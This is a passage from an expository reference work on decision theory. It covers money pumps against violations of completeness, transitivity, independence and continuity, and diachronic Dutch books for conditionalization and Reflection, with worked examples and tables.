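In Dougherty's own pump, by contrast, all three trades take place. Jones starts with a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she already has. The seller offers her strawberry for vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade improves her holding whether or not she makes the other two, so she makes all three. She ends up with the same three pints and less money.

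She has a pint of each flavour from the start, so the seller can make every offer regardless of how she answered the last one. Only carry-over links the trades, since all the pints end up in the same freezer. Leaving out the third swap leaves her with one pint of strawberry and two of chocolate, so she has paid for a different collection rather than for the one she started with.

Dougherty's argument does not need backward induction, but it covers fewer cases. The goods must come in units, and Jones's preferences must not depend on how many she has. This excludes the case of the candidate choosing among three professorships, who can't hold all three at once. Jones must also be able to assume that accepting one swap will not change how she responds to the others. Dougherty thinks she can assume this if her preferences stay the same and she always acts on them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz are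 less sure, because a choice she makes now could damage her rationality later.

### A loss or a tax

Isaac Levi doubts that paying the persistent exploiter shows any irrationality, as Rabinowicz (2014) explains in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. When the agent considers the first offer, she can accept or refuse it, but she can only predict how she will answer the later ones. Refusing every offer is therefore not one of her options, so she never chooses something worse than an alternative she has. According to Levi, she is merely paying a tax on her preferences, and changing them to avoid the tax would be a case of sour grapes.

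The objection applies equally to the upfront pump. In reply, Gustafsson accepts that paying at the first offer seems rational given the candidate's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cyclic structure makes A unattainable for her.

That is only half of the explanation, as the deletion test shows. If the offer of C is removed and her cyclic preferences stay the same, she keeps A. The cycle prevents her from keeping A only in combination with the offers. Someone who thinks rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation can still blame the cycle, but Levi can reasonably call the rest of the situation a tax collector.

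Rabinowicz instead changes the story so that the agent could settle all her answers in advance but deals with each offer as it comes. She could then refuse every offer, and she loses money because she never considers doing so. He concludes that the pump supports the advice to avoid cyclic preferences if you are going to make your decisions one at a time. Whether an agent who makes a plan can also stick to it is a separate dispute about resolute choice.

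Levi has his own argument against cyclic preferences, which needs no linked trades. Suppose the candidate is offered all three contracts at once and may take one. For each contract, there is another she prefers, so she has no rational choice. Rabinowicz replies that a preference between two options concerns a choice between those two, and need not settle what to choose from three. One of the contracts could be a reasonable choice from the full set even though she would reject it if she had to choose between it and a particular one of the others. He calls such cycles "benign". Levi's argument fails against a benign cycle, but the pump still works, because at each step she compares only two final outcomes, never all three.

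In the 2000 paper, Rabinowicz also describes a pump in which nobody has cyclic preferences. A married couple share assets that either can trade without the other's consent. Of the three contracts, the wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. The wife trades A for C, the husband trades C for B, and the wife pays to trade B for A. The couple are back with A and have less money, though neither has done anything irrational. Rabinowicz suggests that the different moments of one person's life may be no better coordinated than the couple.

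The comparison is imperfect. As Gustafsson points out in reply to a similar argument by Hedden, an agent in a money pump has the same preferences at every moment, so one would expect her to cooperate with herself, whereas the husband and wife disagree. But the example still shows how much carry-over contributes. If the couple kept separate property, the husband could not trade away what his wife had just acquired, and their disagreement would cost them nothing.

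### When the later offers might not come

So far the candidate has been certain that the dean will offer B and C if she refuses to pay. The calculation below, also original to this reference, replaces that certainty with a probability q.

If she refuses to pay, then with probability q the dean goes on to offer B and then C, as before. Otherwise he makes no more offers and she keeps A. She knows q in advance, and she finds out which case she is in before she has to answer the offer of B. Let her utilities be 1 for A, 1 − e for A-minus and 0 for B, where e is between 0 and 1. Then e is the utility she loses by paying, as a share of the difference in utility between A and B.

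If the later offers come, she will take B, for the same reason as before. Refusing to pay therefore has an expected utility of

q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q.

Paying gives her 1 − e for certain. She pays only if this is greater than 1 − q, that is, only if e is less than q. So the most the dean can extract is proportional to the probability that he will make the later offers.

Suppose that she would pay any amount under $400 to have A instead of B, and that every dollar in this range matters equally to her.

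| Probability of the later offers | The dean must charge less than |
|---|---|
| 100% | $400 |
| 50% | $200 |
| 5% | $20 |
| 1% | $4 |

To collect his usual $20, the dean needs her to think the later offers more than 5% likely.

The calculation gives utilities only to A, A-minus and B, because her preferences among these do not form a cycle. No utilities could represent her preferences among A, B and C, since A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The calculation therefore assumes that she weighs risks in the orthodox way when C is not involved, even though her preferences are cyclic when it is. An agent with cyclic preferences might not do this.

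The second assumption is that she gets both of the later offers or neither. If the offer of B could come without the offer of C, then when offered B she would have to compare it with a gamble between C, which she ranks below B, and A, which she ranks above B. Her preferences among the three contracts do not settle that comparison.

If both assumptions hold, the possible payment becomes very small as q falls, but it reaches zero only when q does. That is enough for Gustafsson's argument, because he regards any such payment, however small, as a sign of irrationality. The payment can be worth less than the smallest coin, since he allows the exploiter to charge a small chance of losing a coin instead of the coin itself.

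The amount does matter to anyone who wants to know how much money the candidate will lose because of her cyclic preferences. If the probability that she meets such a dean once is r, and the probability that he would then follow through is q, her average loss from that meeting is less than r × q × $400. If r is 10% and q is 5%, that is less than $2.

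## Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity: which arguments need linked offers

Cyclic preferences are only one way to depart from expected utility theory. Gustafsson defends the theory's four axioms in this order: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. From transitivity onwards, he uses axioms he has already defended, so if an early argument depends on linked offers, any later argument that uses its conclusion does too.

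### Options the agent cannot rank

Suppose the dean can also arrange a seat in the city orchestra for the candidate, who holds the professorship. She has thought hard about both careers and ranks neither above the other, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, attaching a $20 fee to one would make her prefer the other, but it doesn't. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. A preferential gap is different from not having compared two options yet, because it depends on how she would rank them if she did compare them.

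Completeness gets its practical content from how an agent responds to small fees. If an agent who obeys expected utility theory simply relabelled her indifferences as gaps, she would behave as before and be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore defines a gap so that, for at least one of the two options, adding a small fee to it leaves the gap in place. He also assumes that if a gap survives a fee on one option, it survives a fee on the other. He admits that this assumption is substantial, but he needs it because his pump attaches fees to both options.

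The obvious pump has two offers. The dean offers her the orchestra seat in exchange for the professorship, and if she accepts, he offers the professorship back for the seat plus $20. Neither trade gives her something she ranks below what she holds, so she may make both and end up paying $20 for the contract she started with. But she may also stop after the first trade, in which case she has swapped one contract for another and lost no money.

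Gustafsson argues that the first trade is the mistake. By a principle he calls decision-tree separability, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Once she holds the orchestra seat, the free professorship is out of reach, and she has no preference between the two options that remain, so the second trade can't be the mistake. He adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, which makes the first trade a mistake even if she would have stopped at the orchestra. This gives a rule of precaution that an agent shouldn't give up an option to face a choice between a soured version of it and something she doesn't prefer to that soured version.

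The rule protects her from the two-offer pump, but the Precaution Money Pump turns it against her. She again starts with the professorship. As in the upfront pump, accepting any offer ends the dealing:

1. Keep the professorship for $20.
2. Keep the professorship for $40.
3. Take the orchestra seat for free.
4. Take the orchestra seat for $20.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the professorship for free. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, because the fee doesn't give her a preference between the two options. At the third she can take the orchestra seat for free or go on to a point where she might pay $20 for it, so precaution requires her to take it now. The second offer is therefore a choice between the professorship less $40 and the orchestra seat, and she might choose either. At the first she can pay $20 for the professorship or go on to a point where she might pay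 $40 for it, so precaution requires her to pay the $20.

The deletion test from the cyclic pump shows what each offer contributes, assuming no fee is large enough to close the gap.

| Offer removed | What she does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| None | Must pay $20 | Professorship less $20 |
| Professorship for $20 | May pay $40 or take the orchestra seat | Professorship less $40, or orchestra |
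| Professorship for $40 | May pay $20 or take the orchestra seat | Professorship less $20, or orchestra |
| Orchestra for free | Refuses to pay for the professorship | Professorship, or orchestra less $20 |
| Orchestra for $20 | Refuses to pay for the professorship | Professorship or orchestra |

The $40 offer looks absurd after she has turned down the same thing for $20, but without the $40 offer she is free not to pay. Paying for the professorship is reasonable only if she gets both orchestra offers. So the pump links four choices, and the dean makes only one of the offers.

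The precaution itself is the weakest point. If the candidate is certain that she would never pay $20 for an orchestra seat she had just refused for free, she seems to have nothing to guard against. Gustafsson replies that his argument for the rule makes no assumption about what she expects to do. A requirement to stick to her own way of breaking ties would help her, but it conflicts with separability because it makes the last choice depend on options she has already passed up. His reply is therefore only as strong as the case for separability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen has proposed a choice rule that keeps agents with incomplete preferences safe from money pumps.

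Other arguments against gaps in preferences involve no trades. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) compares lotteries over the lives of two people. If it succeeds, the case against incomparable options doesn't depend on linked offers.

### Turning other failures of transitivity into a cycle

An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson illustrates this with a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three.

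The upfront pump doesn't work on her as she stands, because it needs a strict preference at each step. Gustafsson's remedy is to break the ties with small payments. Suppose she would pay up to 10 cents to have three lumps instead of one. Then she has these preferences:

- She prefers one lump for free to two lumps for 2 cents, because they taste the same to her and one is cheaper.
- She prefers two lumps for 2 cents to three lumps for 4 cents, for the same reason.
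- She prefers three lumps for 4 cents to one lump for free, because she can taste the difference and thinks it worth 4 cents.

This is a cycle, so a café owner can use the upfront pump. She holds a cup with one lump. He offers to let her keep it for 1 cent, then offers two lumps for 2 cents, then three lumps for 4 cents. She pays 1 cent for the cup she already had. Without the offer of three lumps, she would refuse the other two offers and keep her cup for free.

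The conversion assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two options prefers either one to a soured version of the other. This is a special case of transitivity, and some apparently reasonable people violate it. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson answers that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so a variant of the Precaution Money Pump applies. For this traveller, the argument needs four linked offers instead of three, as well as the disputed rule of precaution.

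Another conversion uses gambles instead of payments. The coffee drinker compares three tickets, each of which gives a cup according to the colour of a ball.

| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Second | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Third | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

The first ticket is better for her than the second if the ball is red, the second is better than the third if it is blue, and the third is better than the first if it is white. In each comparison, she is indifferent if the ball is any other colour. By a dominance principle, she should prefer a ticket that is at least as good whatever happens and better in some case, so her preferences among the tickets form a cycle.

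All three tickets must depend on the same draw, but the draw can take place after the trading is over. This version therefore needs a chance event, but not offers both before and after it. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, calls Gustafsson's use of such gambles the most interesting attempt up to that time to extend the money pump beyond cyclic preferences. One reason to doubt the dominance principle is that, if the three colours are equally likely, every ticket gives a one-in-three chance of each cup, so someone who judges tickets only by their chances would be indifferent between all three.

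For the weaker axiom, which requires only strict preferences to be transitive, Gustafsson uses a separate pump that avoids both conversions. It targets an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. She starts with A and is offered a worse version of A, then B, then a slightly improved C, then C itself. She accepts the first offer, for reasons that again include precaution.

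The argument for full transitivity relies on precaution and completeness because the axiom also forbids a case where the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but can't rank A against C. If the argument for completeness fails, Gustafsson's money pumps against cycles of preferences and indifferences with at least one strict preference remain available, because they convert the cycle into a strict one without relying on completeness.

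### An offer on each side of a chance event

The pumps so far need several offers but no change in what the agent knows about the world. The pump for independence also needs such a change. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she risks getting nothing either way. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, so by independence her preference should not have reversed.

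In the Independence Money Pump built from these numbers, she starts with a ticket that depends on a die and a coin. If the die shows 1 to 4, she gets a coin toss for $3 million. If it shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing. Before the roll, the exploiter says he will make no further offers if she pays him $100. If she refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, he offers her a sure $1 million in place of the coin toss.

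| What she does | Die 1–4, coin wins | Die 1–4, coin loses | Die 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both offers | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses to pay, then takes the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Pays $100 before the roll | $2,999,900 | −$100 | −$100 |

Each column has a probability of one in three. She knows that if the die shows 1 to 4 she will take the million, so refusing to pay gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers her ticket to that chance, and we can assume she would prefer even her ticket minus $100. So she pays and ends up $100 worse off in every column than if she had refused both offers.

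The exploiter needs both offers to make her pay for the ticket she already had. If he can't make the later offer, she has nothing to fear from the roll and keeps her ticket for free. If he can make only the later offer, she takes the million when the die allows it. Before the roll she would have ranked that result below her ticket, but it isn't a soured version of the ticket, because in one column it leaves her a million dollars better off.

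The exploiter also has to reach her after the die lands and before the coin does. If they land together, she never holds the coin toss on its own, so nobody can offer to replace it, and her preference for the sure million can't be used against her preference for the ticket. The exploiter doesn't need to know the die's result in advance, but he has to see it as soon as she does. Like the dean in the upfront pump, he also has to stay away once she pays, or she would have no reason to pay.

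The previous estimate of how the payment shrinks when later offers become less likely doesn't apply to her, because it weighs chances in a way that assumes independence.

Gustafsson assumes little about the agent here, and assumes neither completeness nor transitivity. But the pump establishes only a weak version of the axiom, on which the mixture cannot reverse a preference. Expected utility theory needs a stronger version, on which the mixture also cannot turn a preference into indifference or a preferential gap. Completeness rules out the gap. To rule out indifference, Gustafsson makes the preferred option slightly worse. Transitivity and a dominance principle then yield a full reversal, so the same pump applies. The stronger result therefore also depends on the four-offer argument for completeness.

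### Allais preferences

The best-known apparent counterexample to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. It involves four lotteries, which can share one set of 100 numbered balls:

| Lottery | 1 ball | 10 balls | 89 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

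Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. The two choices differ only in what the 89 balls pay, and within each choice those balls pay the same in both lotteries. So on the straightforward version of independence, what they pay should not affect the preference.

These preferences don't determine how the agent ranks a sure million against a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which is what remains when the 89 balls are taken away. The die-and-coin pump requires such a ranking, so Gustafsson uses a larger pump. The agent starts with a ticket that gives her L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to let her keep the ticket for $100. If she refuses, he waits for the toss and then offers to swap her L3 for L4 if the coin lands heads, or her L2 for L1 if it lands tails, for $200 in either case. She would accept either swap, assuming her preferences are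 strong enough that she would pay $200 for it.

Her ticket gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Before the toss, she can see that swapping after it would leave her with the same chances, less $200. So she pays $100 now to avoid paying $200 later without improving her chances.

An agent who dislikes risk can't easily object to that last comparison. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais preferences but accepts a stronger dominance principle than the one he uses here.

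The pump contains three choices, though she would face at most two of them, and the coin toss must come after the first choice and before the others. If the exploiter can't trade after the toss, she keeps her ticket without paying. If he could trade only after heads, or only after tails, the Allais preferences alone wouldn't determine whether she pays. The full pump works because, whichever way the coin lands, she will then want a swap that she doesn't want before the toss.

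### Ambiguity aversion and the arrival of news

The same kind of foreseen change of mind arises when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, someone draws one ball from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red to one that pays $100 if it is black, since they know how many balls are red. But they prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow, since they know that 60 balls are black or yellow.

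Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, target an agent who, for a less ambiguous claim H and a more ambiguous claim U, prefers a bet on H to the same bet on U and also prefers a bet against H to the same bet against U. In the urn, H is "red" and U is "black". They prove that such an agent must prefer one bet to another now while knowing that she will lose that preference whatever she learns about some further claim.

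The further claim in their proof is that H and U are either both true or both false. In the urn this means that the ball is yellow, because it can't be both red and black. Consider what happens when someone tells the agent whether it is yellow:

- If it is, the bets on red and on black both lose, while the bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" both win. She no longer has a reason to prefer either bet in either pair.
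- If it isn't, both pairs come down to a choice between red and black. Either she now prefers red, or she doesn't.

Whatever she learns about whether the ball is yellow, she will lose one of her two original preferences. If she doesn't prefer red to black once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, she loses her original preference for red over black. If she does, she also prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" at that point, so she loses her original preference for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

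The proof assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive before and after she learns something. It also assumes that possibilities she has ruled out stop affecting her comparisons. For example, someone who learns that the winning number in a lottery of 500 was either 5 or 18 needs to look only at what the tickets pay on those two numbers. Many defenders of ambiguity aversion can accept this second assumption, because the principle they reject is about her preferences before she learns anything.

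To see how the pump works, suppose an agent will prefer a bet on red to one on black if she learns that the ball isn't yellow. She holds a $100 ticket on "black or yellow" that carries a $1 fee whatever happens. Before the announcement, the exploiter offers to stop trading if she pays another $1. If she refuses, she hears whether the ball is yellow. Whatever she hears, he then offers to exchange her ticket for one on "red or yellow" that carries no fee.

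She would accept whether or not the ball is yellow. If it is, both tickets win and the new one saves her $1. If it isn't, she prefers the new bet. Refusing therefore amounts to choosing "red or yellow" now, but she currently prefers "black or yellow" even if it costs her $2. So she pays the extra dollar to keep a ticket she could have kept without paying it.

The argument needs the offers after the news, because without them the news can't lead her to trade, and she refuses to pay. It also needs the news, because otherwise she would turn down "red or yellow" and keep her ticket. But it doesn't need the offer made when the ball is yellow. Without that offer, if she refuses to pay, she ends up as if she held "red or yellow", except that she owes $1 when the ball is yellow. That is worse than before, so she still pays. One offer before the announcement and one after "not yellow" are therefore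 enough.

Ellsberg wrote that ambiguity-averse behaviour doesn't amount to "throwing away utility", and *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that ambiguity aversion can't be money-pumped. Elga and Gustafsson's result shows otherwise for any agent who meets their assumptions and deals with such an exploiter. Earlier results covered fewer agents. For example, Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 result relied on lotteries with stated probabilities and on a stronger form of backward induction.

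The new proof doesn't cover two groups of agents. The first group uses ambiguity only to break exact ties, and Elga and Gustafsson don't count these agents as ambiguity-sensitive because they wouldn't pay anything to avoid ambiguity. The second group follows theories in which ambiguity produces preferential gaps, which the proof excludes by assuming completeness. Against the second group, Elga and Gustafsson refer back to the money pumps for incomplete preferences, so this part of their case depends on precaution and four linked offers but doesn't require any news between the offers.

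### Continuity and the single offer

Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. She violates continuity, which requires her to accept the risk if it is small enough. Gustafsson's argument against her needs only one offer.

Suppose she has two candy bars and a tiny risk of death, and the exploiter offers to remove the risk for 10 cents. She prefers having two bars and 10 cents less to having one bar, and she prefers one bar to two bars with any risk of death, so by transitivity she accepts. She would pay the same 10 cents if the risk were a thousand times smaller. At a risk of one in a billion, she pays $100 million per death avoided, and at one in a trillion, $100 billion. The exploiter gets 10 cents for certain, while removing the risk almost certainly makes no difference to what happens to her.

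A mirror-image money pump works on an agent who would accept any risk of the worst outcome for a chance of the best. She starts with the worst outcome and pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of the best one.

Neither agent suffers a certain loss, since the tiny chance might matter. Gustafsson therefore replaces his usual principle with one that forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit, which he concedes may be less plausible. An ordinary money pump can't establish continuity, because some preferences violate it, satisfy the other three axioms and never lead to a sure loss. An agent who values avoiding death infinitely more than a candy bar could also be willing to pay. Gustafsson finds it fanatical to pay any finite amount for any reduction in the risk, but he grants that an infinite difference in value might justify it.

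His list of assumptions here omits decision-tree separability and backward induction, since there is no later choice to predict and nothing has to carry over from an earlier one. But it includes completeness, transitivity and the stronger version of independence, which he uses to exclude less direct violations of continuity and which he defended with sequences of offers. If an agent says outright that she would pay 10 cents to remove any risk of death, however small, she can be confronted with the single offer without any of these three assumptions. For other violators, the argument still depends indirectly on linked offers.

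The table counts every choice that the agent must foresee, including those that the exploiter's offer never reaches.

| Axiom or target | Pump | Linked choices | Chance event or news between offers? | What survives without the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Precaution | 4 | No | The gap, at no cost to the agent; any argument that uses no trades |
| Transitivity | Upfront, after conversion into a cycle | 3 | No | The cycle among soured options or gambles, but no payment |
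| Transitivity of strict preference | Strict-Preference | 4 | No | The non-transitive preferences, but no payment |
| Independence | Independence | 2 | Yes | The reversed preference; the agent keeps its lottery |
| Allais preferences | Constant-Outcomes | 3, at most 2 faced | Yes | The foreseen change of mind; the agent keeps its ticket |
| Ambiguity aversion | Elga and Gustafsson's | 3, at most 2 faced; 2 are enough | Yes | The proof that a preference will reverse |
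| Continuity | Lexi-Optimist and Lexi-Pessimist | 1 | No | The single offer, but not the defence of the other axioms it uses |

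## Bets made before and after learning something

The pump against ambiguity aversion worked because the agent could foresee that news would change her preferences. A Dutch book can exploit a foreseeable change of belief in much the same way, with some bets placed before the news and another after. The usual target is an agent who breaks a rule called conditionalization.

An agent's conditional credence in H given E is her credence in H on the supposition that E is true. As long as her credence in E is above zero, it equals

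P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Conditionalization requires that when someone learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H equal her old conditional credence in H given E. Suppose a racegoer has credence 0.5 that it will rain tonight, and credence 0.3 that it will rain and Juniper will win tomorrow's race. Her conditional credence in a win given rain is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If she wakes up and learns only that it has rained, her credence in a win should become 0.6.

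The laws of probability don't require this, because they only constrain credences held at the same time. If she wakes up with credence 0.4 that Juniper will win and 0.6 that he won't, her credences are coherent in the morning, as they were the night before. To exploit her, a bookie has to trade with her on both occasions.

### The Lewis-Teller strategy

David Lewis worked out how to do this, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973, crediting Lewis. Suppose the racegoer follows a rule of thumb never to give a horse a credence above 0.4 on wet ground. If it rains, her credence in Juniper will then be 0.4 instead of 0.6.

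In the evening, the bookie sells her two tickets at prices she considers fair. One costs 60 cents and pays $1 if Juniper wins, but the bookie cancels it and refunds her if it doesn't rain. The other costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if it rains. In the morning, he comes back only if it has rained, and buys from her a ticket that pays $1 if Juniper wins, for 40 cents, a price she now considers fair.

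| Bet | Rain, Juniper wins | Rain, Juniper loses | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the Juniper ticket in the evening | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 |
| Buys the rain ticket in the evening | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Sells a Juniper ticket in the morning | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | No bet |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

If it rains, she has bought a ticket for 60 cents and sold an identical one for 40, so she loses 20 cents on Juniper whether or not he wins. If it stays dry, she breaks even on Juniper. The rain ticket gains her 10 cents if it rains and costs her 10 cents if it doesn't, so she loses 10 cents overall either way. In general, the certain loss is her credence in the evidence times the gap between her conditional credence and the credence she moves to, here 0.5 × 0.2. If her rule of thumb took her above 0.6 instead, the bookie would reverse the two Juniper trades but still sell her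 the rain ticket.

In 1987 Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that no bookie can do this to an agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the laws of probability. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends both results to evidence that had probability zero beforehand, such as the exact value of a continuously varying quantity. Rescorla also distinguishes these theorems from the arguments philosophers build on them. A theorem can establish that the racegoer will lose money, but showing that anything is wrong with her beliefs requires a further argument.

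### Taking away one of the visits

The bookie visits twice, and each visit contributes differently to the loss. The last column averages the results, weighted by the racegoer's evening credences of 0.3 for rain and a win, 0.2 for rain and a loss, and 0.5 for no rain.

| Bookie's visits | Rain, Juniper wins | Rain, Juniper loses | No rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening and morning | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
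| Evening only | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 | $0 |
| Morning only | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | $0 | −$0.10 |

If the bookie can't come back, she has two fair bets and a chance of making 50 cents. She still moves to 0.4 when it rains, but doing so costs her nothing.

If he comes only in the morning, she may make money, but she expects, by her evening credences, to lose 10 cents, because she will sell for 40 cents a ticket that she now values at 60 cents on the supposition of rain. So the whole expected loss comes from the morning trade, and the evening bets make it certain.

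This leaves an argument for conditionalization that needs only one visit. In the evening, she should want to drop her rule of thumb if she expects any morning decision to depend on whether her credence is 0.4 or 0.6, even if nobody is trying to exploit her. But the argument uses her evening credences to evaluate the morning decision, so it won't persuade someone who trusts the rule of thumb more. The certain loss was supposed to settle the question without favoring either one, but it requires both visits.

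### What the bookie must know

The bookie must know in the evening how the racegoer will change her credence in Juniper if it rains. If he knew only her evening credences, he couldn't tell whether to sell her the Juniper ticket or buy one from her. Suppose he sold it for 60 cents and found in the morning that her credence had risen to 0.8. He could buy it back at a loss of 20 cents or leave the bets in place and hope to win. If her credence will fall instead, he also needs some idea of how far, so that he doesn't make the rain ticket too large. For example, if she will lose 20 cents on the Juniper ticket when it rains, a rain ticket that costs 20 cents and pays 40 would let her break even.

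Mahtani normally lets the bookie see only the agent's current credences. For this strategy, she also has to let him see the agent's update plan, meaning the credences the agent would adopt after each thing she might learn. The racegoer presumably knows her own rule of thumb, so the bookie has no unfair advantage. If he knew it and she didn't, he would be more like the bookie who has already seen how the coin landed.

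Forgetting raises a harder question about what the bookie may know. Suppose someone eating meatballs tonight is certain that she is eating them. A year later she has forgotten, and her credence that she ate meatballs that night is only 0.1, although she has learned nothing that counts against it. She has violated conditionalization, but she doesn't seem incoherent. Mahtani considers an amended rule that applies only when an agent gains evidence without losing any. A Dutch-book argument for the original rule needs a bookie who knows what the agent will believe even if she forgets things, while an argument for the amended rule needs one who knows only what she would believe if she forgot nothing. Mahtani leaves open which of these the bookie should be allowed to know.

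In the morning, the bookie and the racegoer must also learn the same thing, and Lewis assumed that neither could be mistaken about it. Rescorla (2022), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, drops this assumption and finds that the original strategy fails. Suppose a faulty weather report convinces both of them that it rained when it didn't. The evening's Juniper ticket is void and the racegoer has lost 10 cents on the rain ticket, but the Juniper ticket she sold for 40 cents is still valid. If Juniper loses, she keeps the 40 cents and is 30 cents ahead overall.

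Rescorla's solution is to also void the morning ticket if it didn't in fact rain, and to have the bookie offer that ticket whatever the report says. If the report says the night was dry, she expects the bookie to cancel the ticket, so she has no objection to selling it. She now loses 10 cents in every case, including those where the report is wrong. But the bookie has to come back every time, instead of only after a report of rain.

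A further assumption concerns what else the agent might have learned. Suppose Juniper, Bramble and Clover have run a race, and the racegoer has credence 1/3 in each having won. A steward is about to name a loser other than Juniper. If he names Bramble and she conditionalizes on the fact that Bramble lost, her credence in Juniper rises to 1/2. The same happens if he names Clover. A bookie can therefore buy a $1 ticket on Juniper from her for 33 cents before the announcement and sell her one for 50 cents after it. She loses 17 cents for certain, even though she conditionalized.

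The problem arises because "Bramble lost" and "Clover lost" can both be true. She could avoid the loss by conditionalizing on the fact that the steward said what he did. If he picks at random when he has a choice, her credence in Juniper then stays at 1/3. But Gallow argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that an agent's total evidence could sometimes be either of two compatible claims. In such cases, whether a change of belief exposes the agent to a sure loss depends on what else she might have learned, which the usual rule of conditionalization ignores. Gallow concludes that the Dutch-book arguments for conditionalization are invalid.

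### Agents with no fixed rule

The racegoer may also have no rule of thumb and make up her mind in the morning. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that such an agent gives the bookie no plan to bet against. The bookie can't know in the evening whether to sell her the Juniper ticket or buy it from her.

Gallow agrees that his bookie, who knows only what the agent might learn, has no strategy against someone who picks her new credences at random. The argument for conditionalization therefore requires a separate premise that ideally rational agents follow some rule when they learn things. The Lewis-Teller strategy can't support that premise, because it works only on agents who have a rule. At most, it shows that an agent who adopts a rule should adopt conditionalization.

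Having no rule won't protect her from every bookie. Suppose she can say in the evening how likely she is to wake up with credence 0.4, and doesn't think that waking up with it would be any sign of how Juniper will run. A bookie can then sell her bets on her own future credence. Van Fraassen's best-known Dutch book consists of bets of this kind.

### Betting on one's own future beliefs

In 1984, van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which requires an agent to treat her future self as an expert. On the supposition that she will have credence r in a claim tomorrow, her credence in it today should also be r:

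P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r.

P₀ stands for her credences today and P₁ for her credences tomorrow. If she doesn't know what she will believe tomorrow, her credence today should be the average of the credences she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

A juror has credence 3/4 that a defendant is guilty. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a lawyer's speech will lower her credence to 1/2 tomorrow. She also thinks the speech is equally likely to work whether or not the defendant is guilty, so her credence in guilt given that the speech works is still 3/4, which violates Reflection.

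These bets against her use numbers from Rabinowicz. Today, a bookie sells her a ticket for $1 that pays $5 if her credence tomorrow is 1/2. He also sells her a ticket for $15 that pays $20 if the defendant is guilty, and he will refund the $15 if her credence tomorrow is not 1/2. If it is 1/2, he will pay her $10 tomorrow for a ticket that pays him $20 if the defendant is guilty.

| Bet | Speech works, guilty | Speech works, innocent | Speech fails |
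|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket on her own credence | +$4 | +$4 | −$1 |
| Buys the guilt ticket today | +$5 | −$15 | $0 |
| Sells a guilt ticket tomorrow | −$10 | +$10 | No bet |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

The structure is the same as in the Lewis-Teller strategy, except that what the juror believes tomorrow has taken the place of the rain.

Rabinowicz points out a gap in this argument. If the bookie comes back only when the juror has bought today's tickets, she can foresee the loss and refuse to buy them. He must therefore make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today. If the speech works, she will sell for $10 a ticket she currently values at $15. She thinks this has a one-in-five chance, so on average she expects to lose $1 even if she buys nothing today. Today's tickets are fair, so they don't add to that average loss, but they make it certain. If the bookie adds a small reward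 for each ticket, she prefers to buy them and ends up with a loss she foresaw.

The Lewis-Teller strategy has the same gap. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher both argued that an agent who saw such a scheme coming would turn down the early bets. Skyrms replied in 1993 by asking why the bookie should stop offering bets after a refusal, and concluded that "Seeing it coming does not help." Skyrms's reply works unless the later offer depends on the earlier purchases, in which case Levi's objection works.

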